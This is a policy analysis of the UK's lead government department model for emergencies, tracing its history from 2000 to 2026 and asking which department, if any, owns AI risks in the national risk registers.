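# The UK lead government department principle and the ownership of AI risks

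## How the UK came to give each emergency to one department, up to 2021

Under the lead government department principle, the United Kingdom puts one ministry in charge of each type of national emergency. The lead government department (LGD) studies the risk, plans for it, runs the national response if the emergency happens and answers to Parliament for the result. Floods, animal disease, power cuts and terrorist attacks each have a lead department. It is harder to tell from public documents whether any department leads on the risks of artificial intelligence, and which one. The answer depends on what a lead department has to do and how departments came to be responsible for their hazards.

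Police, fire and ambulance services, councils and utility companies deal with most emergencies without involving a ministry. The UK Government bases this on subsidiarity, the idea that decisions belong at the lowest suitable level (*The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, 2023). When an incident becomes too large or too complicated for local services, the lead department steps in. It works out which other departments the emergency affects, settles who does what and coordinates the work, but it does not take sole responsibility.

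The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, also supports the lead department and runs COBR. COBR is short for the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, at 70 Whitehall, and the name is also used for the meetings that ministers and officials hold there. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* traces COBR to an emergency situation centre that came out of a review after the 1972 miners' strike. Attendance depends on the crisis, and the most senior minister present often chairs the meeting. Departments reach common decisions through COBR but keep their own responsibilities, and each minister remains answerable for his or her own field.

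The constitutional reason for giving each emergency to one department is accountability to Parliament. A permanent secretary, the senior official in a department, answers to the Secretary of State, who answers to Parliament for what that department does. Ministers do not ordinarily answer for one another's departments. A lead department therefore gives MPs a named minister to question about an emergency, which they would not have if a committee alone ran it.

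Planning starts from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious acute risks, those that would occur as distinct events and need an emergency response. The National Risk Register (NRR) is its public version. Each risk has an owner, the department answerable for assessing it and for the plans to prevent the event, respond to it and recover from it. The owner estimates the risk's likelihood and impact and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible form of the event so that everyone plans for the same thing. The Cabinet Office formerly kept two assessments. The Centre for Science and Policy, in *Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS), Cabinet Office*, describes a National Risk Assessment that looked five years ahead at terrorism, accidents and natural hazards, and an NSRA that looked five to twenty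 years ahead at global risks to British security interests.

### Flooding in England

In England, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) assesses the risk of flooding, prepares for it and leads the response. The department for local government, called the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities in 2023, leads the recovery. The lead changes because flood defence is part of Defra's ordinary work, while rehousing families and repairing streets is done largely through councils.

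When a river floods several towns at once, the local services meet in a Strategic Co-ordinating Group, often chaired by a senior police officer. If they need national help, Defra becomes their point of contact in Whitehall. The Cabinet Office's *Responding to Emergencies* (2013), central government's manual in those years, lists the lead department's duties once COBR is open: to produce a handling plan as soon as possible, provide situation reports, check that responders have the resources they need, inform the press and public, and later account to Parliament and give evidence to any inquiry. The Cabinet Office combines the reports of all affected departments into a single summary, the Common Recognised Information Picture, so that ministers work from the same facts. The local government department, which leads on recovery, prepares for that role from the outset. In a wide flood, the two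 departments can be leading at the same time, because recovery may begin in one county while the water is still rising in another.

Defra's *Flooding in England lead government department plan* (2013) also covers the effects of a flood on waste, water and food supply and on farming, all of which are Defra's responsibility. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own flood response because flood defence is devolved.

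### From the fuel protests to a list of leads

The practice of naming lead departments is older than the modern rule. The Home Office had printed a list in its handbook *Dealing with Disaster*, and the Scottish and Northern Irish administrations had equivalents. After 2000, the centre of government took lead departments' preparation more seriously.

In 2000 protests over fuel prices disrupted petrol supplies, and severe floods followed in the autumn. Foot-and-mouth disease broke out on British farms in 2001. Lord Bassam, a government spokesman, conceded in the House of Lords in October 2004 that central plans were "not what they should have been" by the end of the 1990s, after a decade or so with few major national emergencies. He said the floods, the fuel crisis and the epidemic had exposed the weakness (Hansard, 2004).

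The government responded by founding the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, in the summer of 2001. PreventionWeb's *United Kingdom National Platform* gives the month as July, but the minister Christopher Leslie told the Commons in May 2002 that the unit dated from "last June" (Hansard, 2002). A review of emergency planning followed in August 2001, and its subjects included whether all such planning should have a basis in statute. In October 2001, Leslie told MPs that the existing arrangements were "adequate and capable of dealing with a whole series of eventualities" (Hansard, 2001).

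After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Secretariat turned to exceptional disasters, with mass casualties and wide destruction, while departments kept the ordinary ones. *The Role of Lead Government Departments in Planning for and Managing Crises*, a 2002 Cabinet Office paper, shows Defra still leading on foot-and-mouth and flooding, and the transport ministry of the day dealing with a grounded tanker alongside the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and the local council. Because the work was divided this way, the paper cautions that the government had not created the Secretariat to run every crisis, and had not given it the resources or structure to do so. The centre would help and coordinate, and would step in where nobody else had the lead.

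David Blunkett, then Home Secretary, announced an updated list of lead departments on 23 July 2002. His written answer explained that everyone must already know which department is in charge by the time central government has to be involved (Hansard, 2002). The Cabinet Office placed its paper on lead departments in the Commons Library the same day (Hansard, *Civil Contingency Planning*). Under the paper, a nominated department had to plan, train and exercise for its emergencies, keep an equipped emergency centre, know its local and regional contacts, find out what capabilities responders would need and negotiate with the Treasury for any extra money. If no lead was obvious, the Secretariat would take the lead at once and keep it until the Prime Minister endorsed its advice on which department should have it.

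### The guidance of March 2004

In March 2004 the Secretariat turned these duties into a working manual, *The Lead Government Department and its role*. It is the clearest early statement of how a department comes to own an emergency. Under the manual, the lead was generally the department with "day-to-day policy oversight" of the sector that the emergency might affect. The choice therefore followed from departments' existing responsibilities, without a fresh decision about who was best at handling crises. Where those responsibilities did not settle the matter, the head of the Secretariat would judge which department should lead and appoint it.

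The guidance also covered finding and assessing risks before anything happened. Each lead department was to ask which risks in the central planning framework it would lead on, and whether it would also have to lead on any outside the framework. The Secretariat therefore saw ownership as extending to hazards that no central list yet contained. Six specialist desks in the Secretariat looked for risks alongside the departments. They covered the economy and finance; transport, energy and distribution; human and animal health and food safety; water and the environment; media and communications; and social stability, including the government's own ability to keep working. Most of these subjects correspond roughly to existing ministries.

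Departments were mainly responsible for checking their own work. A senior official in each had to provide assurance that its plans rested on a sound process and had been tested. The Secretariat suggested that the evidence could come from managers' reports, exercises, internal audit or outside reviewers. It called the guidance as a whole "a menu for activity", saying that departments differed too much for anything stricter. A department could therefore build a demanding system from the guidance, but it could also comply only on paper, with one of its own officials giving the assurance.

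### Why the Civil Contingencies Act left ministries out

Douglas Alexander, the Cabinet Office minister, published a draft Civil Contingencies Bill on 19 June 2003. He said it would codify existing best practice "at the local level", create a regional tier and modernise emergency powers (Hansard, 2003). The Act that followed is often taken to cover central government as well. The Institute for Government, for example, describes it as setting out responsibilities at local, national, agency and departmental level.

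Section 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, in a part headed "Local arrangements for civil protection", sets out duties to assess the risk of an emergency, maintain plans, publish them where that helps and warn the public. These duties bind only the bodies listed in the first two parts of Schedule 1. The version of the schedule in force in February 2023 lists councils, chief officers of police, fire authorities, NHS bodies and the Environment Agency. Power, gas, water, telephone and transport companies are in a second category, with duties to cooperate and share information. A Secretary of State is listed only for particular operational functions: protecting public health, responding to maritime and coastal emergencies, running highways and, since 2023, the Met Office. The schedule does not name any department as the lead for a type of emergency. Section 2 mentions ministers mostly to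 let them make regulations about how local bodies perform their duties.

The omission was deliberate, and the Lords debated it on 14 October 2004. Lord Lucas moved an amendment that would have given every Secretary of State much the same duties as a county council. Each would have had to assess risks, keep plans, publish what could safely be published, coordinate with colleagues and tell other bodies and the public what the department would do. He argued that a county official facing an emergency needs to know their contact in the ministry and to have worked with that person before. He found the Secretariat's guidance "pretty thin" on how the government would choose the lead department, and he predicted a "long and difficult argument" between departments whenever the choice was in doubt. He added that Parliament had no regular way to find out how well ministries were preparing.

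Bassam replied with the fullest defence of the model from that period. He argued that the department with general responsibility for a policy should also be responsible for emergencies in that area. If the Department of Trade and Industry looked after oil and gas supplies from day to day, it had the most expertise and was best placed to make the contingency plans. He added that spreading the work this way made resilience an ordinary part of every department's business. The government had put in place a central unit, a programme of exercises and the new guidance, he said, "without a duty but with the strong commitment of Ministers".

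He then argued that a duty would not work even if it were desirable. Departments do such different things that any common duty would have to be extremely broad. The government could fill in a broad duty on local bodies with regulations and guidance, but if it did the same for ministries it would be regulating itself, and a later government could read the duty as narrowly as it liked. He thought ministerial commitment was what mattered.

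This argument has some merit, since a vague duty that ministers define for themselves may change very little. But Lucas had also asked for published assessments and a public statement of each department's role, and neither depends much on how a minister reads a general phrase. As a smaller step, he proposed an annual report to Parliament, which would have let outsiders judge whether the commitment was real. Lord Condon, a former head of the Metropolitan Police who had sat on the committee that examined the draft bill, thought the government was presenting a false choice. Ministers had rejected an American-style department of homeland security, but he thought they could still put central government "into a framework of some kind". Bassam promised only to consider how to give Parliament more reassurance, and section 2 did not include the duty on ministries.

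Foot-and-mouth was an awkward case for the argument from expertise. The agriculture ministry had long experience of animal disease, but Lucas said that it had not known what to do at the start and had called on the Army too late. He thought an unrehearsed department was useless, "however full it is of expertise". In the fuel crisis, as in foot-and-mouth, a ministry was clearly in charge on paper before the trouble began, so the failures point to poor preparation more than to a wrong choice of lead department. They also suggest that naming a lead department achieves little unless someone checks what it has done.

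The weakness persisted. In a written answer from before September 2022, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that the Secretariat kept the National Risk Register and that each department was responsible for up-to-date plans in its own sector. The questioner had also asked whether the Ministerial Code contained a duty to keep such plans current, but the government described the Code in general terms and did not point to any such duty.

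### The manuals for central government

Rules for responding to emergencies developed faster than rules for checking preparation. Under *Central Government Arrangements for Responding to an Emergency* (2005), dated 31 March, one department takes overall responsibility for coordinating and presenting the response, while the others remain responsible for their own policy areas. Later manuals kept this form of the principle. The Cabinet Office issued a fuller manual in December 2010 and revised its chapter on England in April 2013. The Amber Book replaced the manual in 2025. According to the publication page of *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011), the government put the list of lead departments on its website as a separate document in January 2011.

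The manual of 2010 sorts emergencies that need central government into three levels.

| Level | Who leads nationally | Examples in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1, significant | The lead department or a devolved administration, normally without a full opening of COBR | Most severe weather; most consular emergencies abroad |
| 2, serious | The lead department, working through COBR | The floods of 2007; swine flu; the London bombings of 7 July 2005 |
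| 3, catastrophic | The Prime Minister | A major natural disaster; an industrial accident on the scale of Chernobyl |

At the third level, the lead department gives up command of the response but remains responsible for planning. The 2004 guidance made the department named in advance responsible for planning and for activating the central arrangements, with no exception for the largest disasters. A department could therefore spend years preparing for an emergency in which the Prime Minister would take over the response on the first day.

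The manual also covers cases that fit no single department in more detail than its predecessors. Where the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office makes a judgement and advises the Prime Minister's office. Where the effects are wide and no department has an obvious claim, the Prime Minister may appoint a minister to lead in a personal capacity, outside the departmental structure, or give the task to a department that would not normally have it. If the cause of an emergency is uncertain and no one can reasonably exclude a terrorist attack, everyone treats it as one, which in Great Britain puts the Home Office in the lead until the facts indicate another cause. The published list was only a "broad expectation". If an event turned out to fall mainly on one department, that department would probably take over, even if the list named another.

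These provisions determine who takes charge once an emergency has begun, but they cannot replace the years of assessment, contact-building and exercises expected of a lead named beforehand. A minister appointed on the day has to rely on whatever others have prepared, which may be very little if no department owned the hazard.

Charles Clarke, Home Secretary during the July 2005 bombings, later warned that COBR meetings could take up the energy of the operational people everyone was relying on, and senior police officers complained that meetings were called too often. But George Eustice, a junior Defra minister during the 2014 floods, told the Institute for Government that COBR had been a good way to get slow local authorities moving after the Christmas break. In both ministers' accounts, COBR was used to press and inform people who already had jobs to do, as its designers intended.

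### What the model takes for granted

The arrangement depends on two assumptions that the official papers mostly leave unstated. The first is that each hazard belongs to a recognisable policy field, so the list of ministries shows which department owns it. The second is that the department that knows the field also has the means to act in it, through its agencies, legal powers, budget and contacts.

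Animal disease fits the model well because one ministry employs the vets, writes the movement rules and knows the farmers. Financial services also fit, because the Treasury makes the policy and leads the response to disruption. When both assumptions hold, the case for the model is strong because the department already has the experts and regular contact with the people it needs, and nobody has to learn a new chain of command during a crisis. The 2010 manual calls this continuity, meaning that an emergency response should build on an organisation's existing functions and familiar ways of working.

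The second assumption was already doubtful in 2004. The Secretariat noted in its guidance that planning at the trade, transport and environment departments depended largely on relationships and management structures in the private sector. A lead department might understand a power network or a port very well but not control it, and was expected to use influence, regulation and goodwill to get the owner to do the work.

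The first assumption fails where an event crosses many fields at once. Flooding does this, but a planned handover between two departments is enough to manage it. A pandemic is harder because the health department is the natural lead for the disease, but other ministers are responsible for schools, borders, policing and wages. COBR met 20 times on Covid-19 in 2020, by the Institute for Government's count, and Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, missed the first five meetings.

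In March 2021 the government committed itself to a "comprehensive national resilience strategy" in the Integrated Review, its statement of security, defence and foreign policy. When the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning asked what part the armed forces would play in the strategy, Paul Wyatt of the Ministry of Defence began by describing a cross-government effort led by the Cabinet Office.

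## The 2022 Resilience Framework and the 2023 list of who owns which emergency

The government published the UK Government Resilience Framework, the strategy promised in the Integrated Review, on 19 December 2022. The UK Government (2022) announced the same day that the Cabinet Office had split its emergency staff into a COBR Unit, which led the response to emergencies, and a Resilience Directorate, which worked on longer-term preparation. The Framework runs to 2030 and covers areas including training, local responders and business. In a fairly short passage on who owns a risk, ministers admitted weaknesses in the lead department model.

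### What ministers promised about ownership

The Resilience Framework (UK Government, 2022) kept the lead government department model. Departments owned most of the risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and ministers thought the arrangement worked "in the vast majority of cases". They saw limits where the effects of a risk crossed from one department or sector into others, as with Covid-19. Officials knew before 2020 that an influenza pandemic was possible, but they treated it as a health emergency, so there was little planning outside health care. One part of government then had to lead the response to an emergency that affected the whole economy.

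Ministers said they would clarify by 2025 who does what for every risk in the NSRA, and that by 2030 there would be "clear ownership of all risks, including complex and catastrophic risks". They did not present this as a radical change, and for many risks they expected only to write down what departments already did. The harder cases were a small number of risks whose ownership was unclear because they spanned several departments or because one failure could set off others. Some of these might need a bespoke arrangement or a change of roles, but the government did not say which risks they were. It also accepted that a lead department needs "clear levers", meaning practical ways to get things done. In 2004 the Secretariat had already doubted that departments had these wherever private companies ran the service.

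The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote that clear ownership of all risks would be a major improvement if the government did the work thoroughly and brought in outside experts.

Ministers promised Parliament an annual statement on the risks facing the country and on the government's performance and preparedness. Lord Lucas had asked for something similar in 2004. The statement gave MPs a regular occasion to ask questions, but it was not an independent check because ministers would write it themselves.

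The Framework also changed what counts as a risk. Officials planned to separate acute from chronic risks more clearly in the NSRA, because the two need different planning. They intended to assess some risks over five years, whereas most had been assessed over two. The Resilience Directorate would also study lasting vulnerabilities, including those caused by rapid technological change.

### The Head of Resilience

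The government created a Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office to give the system a leader. *Government to create new head of resilience role* (Markson, 2022) said the post would oversee departments' emergency planning. The Framework described a more modest role, in which the Head would guide best practice, help departments keep to standards and test their planning "in a meaningful and proportionate way". The Head was not to duplicate or cut across the responsibilities of lead departments, other senior officials or the devolved administrations. Departments remained responsible for having adequate plans and capabilities.

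This partly addressed an old weakness, which was that the 2004 guidance let a department's own officials vouch for its plans. Somebody outside the department could now test them. The government did not say what would happen if a plan failed the test. The description of the post does not give its holder the power to order a department to improve a plan, or to take a risk away from a department that neglects it.

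The Resilience Directorate worked under the Head of Resilience, according to a later UK Government policy paper. Ministers also gained a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council. The Cabinet Office minister who chaired it said it coordinated resilience work at the most senior levels of government.

### The list of August 2023

On 18 August 2023, well before the 2025 deadline, the UK Government published a new edition of its list of leads. For each of 46 types of emergency, the list names the body that identifies and assesses the risk, the body that prevents, prepares for and responds to the emergency, and the body that leads the recovery.

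The introduction to the list divides a lead department's work into six duties:

- anticipation, which means watching for new and changing risks in its own field and updating its assessment to match
- assessment of how an emergency might unfold, including the reasonable worst-case scenario, and of how likely and how damaging each version would be
- prevention and mitigation, to stop the event or make it less severe
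- preparation, meaning plans for response and recovery that the department tests, for example through regular exercises
- response, which covers the decisions and actions that deal with the immediate effects
- recovery, where central government needs to lead it, including long work such as rebuilding infrastructure

Departments must scan for new risks only "within the areas of responsibility assigned to them", so no department has to watch a field until someone assigns it. As in 2004, a department's responsibility includes hazards that no register yet contains, which is why the government made the list's categories broader than the risks in the NRR. But if a hazard begins between two departments' fields, or in both, each department may miss it or expect the other to watch for it.

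The table gives the leads for some of the emergencies, in England where the nations differ.

| Type of emergency | Identifies and assesses | Prepares and responds | Leads recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious human disease, natural or from an accidental laboratory release | Health department | Health department | Health department |
| Volcanic eruption that disrupts air traffic | Met Office identifies, Department for Transport assesses | Department for Transport | Department for Transport |
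| Severe storms | Met Office | The department for each effect; Cabinet Office coordinates if effects cross sectors | The department for each effect |
| Domestic terrorist attack, other than on transport or government | Home Office | Home Office | Decided according to circumstances |
| Malicious chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear release, other than into water supplies | Home Office | Home Office | Defra |
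| Disruption of financial services | Treasury | Treasury | Treasury |
| Disruption of telecommunications | DSIT | DSIT | DSIT |
| Disruption of water supply | Defra | Defra | Defra |

The 2023 list gives the health department the lead on infectious disease at all three stages. This is surprising, because eight months earlier ministers had said in the Framework that treating a pandemic as a health emergency left other departments underprepared. The list's introduction softens this a little by saying that the Cabinet Office would work closely with lead departments on the highest-impact risks and consider how to help them manage effects that spread between sectors. But the row for infectious disease shows no bespoke arrangement of the kind that the Framework had said some risks might need.

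Many rows are divided further by nation. The Scottish and Welsh governments and the Northern Ireland Executive lead on devolved matters, while telecommunications and financial services have one lead for the whole UK. A single emergency can involve both UK government and devolved responsibilities. For example, the energy department in London leads on a failure of the power network in Great Britain, but responsibility for the effect on Scottish schools is devolved. When a crisis in a devolved field crosses a border, the governments concerned are expected to work together.

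### How the Cabinet Office chooses a lead

The Cabinet Office designates each lead department, usually choosing the one with primary policy responsibility for the risk and expertise in the area the emergency would affect.

This rule tests both whether a department is responsible for policy on the source of a danger and whether it is expert in the sector that would be harmed. For financial services and animal disease, the same department meets both tests. The rule gives no guidance when one department makes policy on the source and others know the affected sectors. A similar ambiguity remains in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report, which describes lead departments as those with day-to-day responsibility for "a specific issue or sector".

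The list keeps the older fallback rule for cases in which the lead department is unclear, which the government says are rare. The Cabinet Office still advises the Prime Minister on which department to choose, and until the choice is confirmed, it coordinates the central response and leads where necessary. The PDF edition of the list extends this interim role to recovery operations, but the web version mentions only the response.

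Like its predecessors, the rule applies only once an emergency begins. If a hazard has no owner, the Cabinet Office does not become responsible by default for anticipating, assessing, preventing or preparing for it. The Cabinet Office has the authority to designate a lead in advance for any risk, but someone first has to notice that the risk has no lead.

### Sorting by cause and sorting by sector

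The list mostly assigns deliberate attacks to departments by cause. The Home Office leads on domestic terrorism in Great Britain, sharing attacks on transport with the Department for Transport and attacks on government with the Cabinet Office. The Northern Ireland Office leads on terrorism related to Northern Ireland, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office leads on international attacks. The Home Office also leads on malicious releases of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, except where the target is the water supply, for which Defra leads in England, or where paramilitaries are involved in Northern Ireland.

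Which department leads the response to a disease outbreak can depend on the cause. If a dangerous pathogen spreads naturally or escapes from a laboratory by accident, the health department leads the response in England, and the Health and Safety Executive handles the regulatory side of an escape from a workplace. If somebody releases the pathogen deliberately, the Home Office leads. The patients may need identical treatment, but a deliberate release also calls for an investigation and perhaps for action to prevent another one, and the Home Office works with the police.

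For essential services, the list assigns a lead department according to which service has been disrupted, usually regardless of the cause. One heading covers disruption to critical sectors "due to cyber attack, major software failure, malicious attack and supply chain disruption". The rows beneath it are services such as finance, telecommunications, broadcasting, electricity, water, food and transport. Cyber attack has no row of its own. The Treasury would therefore lead if criminals disabled the payment systems of several banks, while Defra would lead if they used the same software against water companies in England.

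A note under the heading requires other departments to prepare for an emergency's effects on their own sectors and to lead the response to them, with help from the lead department where it holds important means of response. In a telecommunications failure, DSIT would lead on the networks, and the health department would look after hospitals that could no longer make calls.

The government did not apply either principle strictly. The Ministry of Defence joins DSIT if an attack disrupts satellite services, and the Home Office joins the Department for Transport if an attack stops air or sea traffic. The Food Standards Agency leads on contaminated food in England whether the contamination was accidental or malicious. These look like practical decisions about who could do the work, made separately for each emergency.

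Cyber attack has no row in the 2023 list but still receives a good deal of attention. In June 2026 the government published a four-year cyber security strategy for the energy sector, produced jointly by the energy department, the regulator Ofgem, the National Energy System Operator and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber threats. The strategy combines the department's knowledge of the sector with the Centre's knowledge of attacks. Assigning emergencies to departments by sector works better with a specialist body like the Centre, because otherwise every department would have to build the same expertise itself.

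### What the missing row for AI can prove

AI has no row either, and the heading on disruption does not mention it. A department could still lead on some AI risk, because the government left a small number of risk types off the list on national security grounds and did not identify them. The UK Government (2025) also said in its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 that every risk in the NSRA has a lead department, and the Cabinet Office repeated this a year later. If the classified assessment contains an AI scenario and the system works as described, some department owns that scenario.

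The list shows only that the government did not publicly name a department to lead on AI when it published its allocation of emergencies in August 2023. That matters for accountability even if a classified document named one, because MPs cannot easily question a minister about a duty they do not know the minister has.

The government claimed more for the list than outsiders could confirm. In the foreword to a December 2023 progress report, a minister wrote that the model ensures "all known risks to the UK continue to be fully owned and managed" (UK Government, 2023). The word "continue" suggests that these risks already had clear owners, but ministers had admitted in the Framework a year earlier that the ownership of some risks was unclear. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had thought outside review of the allocations important, but the introduction to the list describes none. The claim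 also covers only known risks, so it could be true even if a new hazard that no department had yet recognised had no owner.

The list also predates changes to departments. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities, listed as the lead for flood recovery and in several other rows, had become the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government by July 2026, and that month's reorganisation of Whitehall affected DSIT. Renaming a department does not change its duties, but moving a policy to another department may change which one leads. Under the ordinary designation rule the lead should move with the policy, but the Cabinet Office has to make that decision, and an old list cannot show whether it has. In the web version, some entries in the rows on public disorder and on major sporting and cultural events are also in the wrong column. The PDF has them in the right place.

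The list may have been updated since August 2023. Earlier copies of the UK Government web page that carries it give 18 August 2023 as the date of the last update, but the page later gave 26 November 2026. The Cabinet Office published its *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) on the same November day, a 79-page document intended to give national resilience work a common baseline. The August 2023 allocations are therefore good evidence of who led on what at that date, but not of who led at the end of 2026.

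### Why AI fits neither principle well

Sorting emergencies by cause works for terrorism because one group of specialists handles it. Police and intelligence officers investigate attackers in much the same way whether the target is a train or a concert hall. AI risks call for different specialists because they arise in different ways. Criminals can use a model as a tool, a company can install a system that fails through bad design, and a system might act outside human direction without anyone intending it. A department that owned a single "AI" row could probably do only some of the work of preventing crime, testing products and keeping control of advanced systems. The row would also overlap with existing ones, since a malicious chemical release is the Home Office's emergency whatever tools the attacker used.

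Sorting by sector avoids that problem but leaves no department responsible for the underlying fault. Suppose banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on one supplier's model, and it begins to fail everywhere at once. Each department would rightly lead on its own sector, but somebody would also have to find the fault in the shared system and get the supplier to correct or withdraw it. Being responsible for banks or hospitals does not by itself give a department that task.

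The designation rule does not settle which department should own AI risks, because its two tests point to different departments. DSIT held AI policy from 2023, so it had the stronger claim based on the source of the danger, but expertise in the areas that AI might damage is spread across most of Whitehall.

The row for severe storms is a possible model for AI risks, since a storm also has one source and many effects. The Met Office identifies the risk, each department deals with the damage in its own field, and the Cabinet Office coordinates from the start where the effects are likely to cross sectors. Under a similar division for AI, a technical body would detect danger and departments would handle the consequences in the fields they know. But nobody can prevent a storm, so the arrangement doesn't need a department with power over the source. An AI system has a developer and an operator,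 and somebody may be able to correct it, restrict it or switch it off. Much of the value of owning the risk would lie in that power, which the storm model does not assign to any department.

Which department owns a risk arguably matters much less for response and recovery than for anticipation, assessment and prevention. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government explains that it prepares for the consequences many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause". A household without electricity needs the same help whether a storm, a hostile state or a faulty program cut the supply. But a department cannot judge how likely a failure is, or reduce the chance of it, without understanding how it would begin.

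A plainer reason for leaving AI out was that the government designed the categories around emergencies, and the official registers class AI as a chronic risk. The 2025 Resilience Action Plan explains that chronic risks generally call for changes in strategy, operations or policy, and less often for an emergency response. A list of who leads in an emergency has no obvious place for them, although the plan accepts that a chronic risk can make emergencies more likely and more serious.

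## AI enters the risk registers as a chronic risk, 2023 to 2025

The government published a new edition of the National Risk Register on 3 August 2023, two weeks before its list of lead departments. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that AI had never featured in the register before. AI appeared in a short passage on chronic risks, the lasting challenges that wear down a country's economy, security or way of life. It was not among the 89 acute risks in the new edition, which were grouped into nine themes, from terrorism to plant disease.

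The 2020 edition gave some chronic risks full entries, but officials left them out of the classified NSRA in 2022, and the public version followed. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) says this was because emergency planners would find the register easier to use if it kept to distinct events. Ministers promised a separate process for chronic risks. Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, called the removal a major shift and counted AI among the dropped risks, which conflicts with Tech Monitor's report. The confusion probably comes from the register, which introduces its notes on chronic risks as examples from earlier editions. But the policies in the note on AI all date from 2021 or later, so Tech Monitor's account fits better.

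### AI in the registers of 2023 and 2025

The main passage on AI in the 2023 edition is two sentences long. It follows an explanation that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious, as climate change does with floods. The passage describes AI as another risk that the government was examining, with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its examples are an increase in harmful misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. Neither is a sudden event, so it is unclear which acute risks officials had in mind.

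The separate note on AI is mostly about policy. Officials accepted that AI carried a range of potential risks and that its effect on society was uncertain, but they did not describe a particular danger. They listed what the government was doing: a Foundation Models Taskforce, a National AI Strategy from 2021, plans to host the first global summit on AI safety, and a promised "central risk function" to identify and monitor AI risks. They did not score AI for likelihood or impact, or name a department as its owner. The register did not name owners for the acute risks either, but a list published two weeks later gave a lead department for most of them.

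The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), published on 16 January, again covers 89 risks in nine themes. It repeats the previous edition's sentences on AI almost word for word, so AI was still "another risk being examined" seventeen months later. Officials replaced the notes on AI policy, climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance with a list of 26 chronic risks, which includes "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" under technology and cybersecurity. The analysis behind the list was still classified.

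By then the government was reassessing NSRA risks on a rolling basis and intended to update the public register the same way. In June 2026, however, the UK Government's web page for the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) still showed 16 January 2025 as the only publication date.

### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK Government published its work on chronic risks as the *Chronic Risks Analysis* on 8 July 2025. The Cabinet Office wrote it with the Government Office for Science, which provides scientific advice to ministers. The analysis has an entry for each of the 26 risks except end-to-end encryption, which the government was still reviewing. Its four pages on AI concentrate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

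The entry attributes AI's rapid progress to better machine learning methods, more computing power and very large training datasets. The computing power used for training doubles every three to four months, according to a 2023 government review cited in the entry. Only a few large technology companies have had enough data and computing power to compete, so the market has become concentrated. The officials worry most that these advances will outpace safety measures, encourage misuse and disrupt society and the economy.

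The officials describe many possible effects of AI. A model trained on biased data can produce unfair decisions, and an attacker can insert harmful data to distort a model's output. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to make child sexual abuse material. AI can also produce convincing disinformation and let less skilled people carry out cyber attacks. As businesses automate office work, they may employ fewer people, which would reduce tax revenue. They also mention privacy, copyright, energy use and inequality between countries.

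They expect easier access to AI, particularly through open-source models, to help less sophisticated attackers in the short term. They are less sure about the longer term, when AI may displace many workers and countries may compete in an AI arms race that makes international agreement harder.

A diagram at the end connects AI with seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of global technology companies. The other two are acute. Frontier AI might help somebody design a biological weapon, which would make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack more likely, and it might help attackers run more sophisticated cyber attacks.

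The analysis gives three examples of government action. The first is the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and advises policy officials. The second is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership with universities, the intelligence agencies and industry that the government announced in 2024. The third is the NHS AI Lab. The analysis warns that these examples may not represent current policy.

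The entry does not name an owner. The AI Security Institute comes closest, but the entry gives it the role of advising the department that makes the policy, without naming that department. The account of the method does not describe ownership of chronic risks either. Officials may have recorded an owner in the earlier classified version, so the public text does not prove that the risk had no owner.

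The entry also omits loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The concern about safety measures falling behind could cover this, but every specific danger in the entry involves people misusing AI, flaws in its output, or economic and social change.

### What the label changes

Both registers list a technological failure at a major retail bank as an acute risk. Under the August 2023 list, the Treasury assesses disruption to financial services. For each risk, the department that owns it consults experts and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, leaving out highly unlikely variations. It then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for terrorism and other malicious acts.

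Officials convert the percentage into a likelihood score from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). They also score the possible harm in seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security. For deaths, a score of 3 means 41 to 200 people, and a score of 5 means more than 1,000. They combine the seven scores into one for overall impact and rate their confidence in the result. In 2025 they gave the bank failure a likelihood of 1% to 5% and a moderate impact.

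Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessment. In a progress report on the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, the UK Government (2025) said it had set up five standing groups of experts for this purpose and would add three more. It also said that if a reassessment shows a risk's impact has risen substantially, the risk becomes a priority for the National Exercising Programme, in which departments rehearse emergencies.

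The *Chronic Risks Analysis* gives AI much less.

| | Acute risk in the NSRA | AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A department or other government body | None named |
| Scenario | A reasonable worst-case scenario | Brief notes on possible trends |
| Scores | Likelihood and impact, with a confidence rating | None |
| Expert review | Expert groups challenge the evidence and scores | Government and outside experts helped choose the risks and tested the evidence |
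| Planning and exercises | The owner plans for the event; a large rise in impact gives priority for exercises | Examples of existing measures; no exercises |
| Reassessment | Rolling | A new analysis planned before the end of the Parliament |

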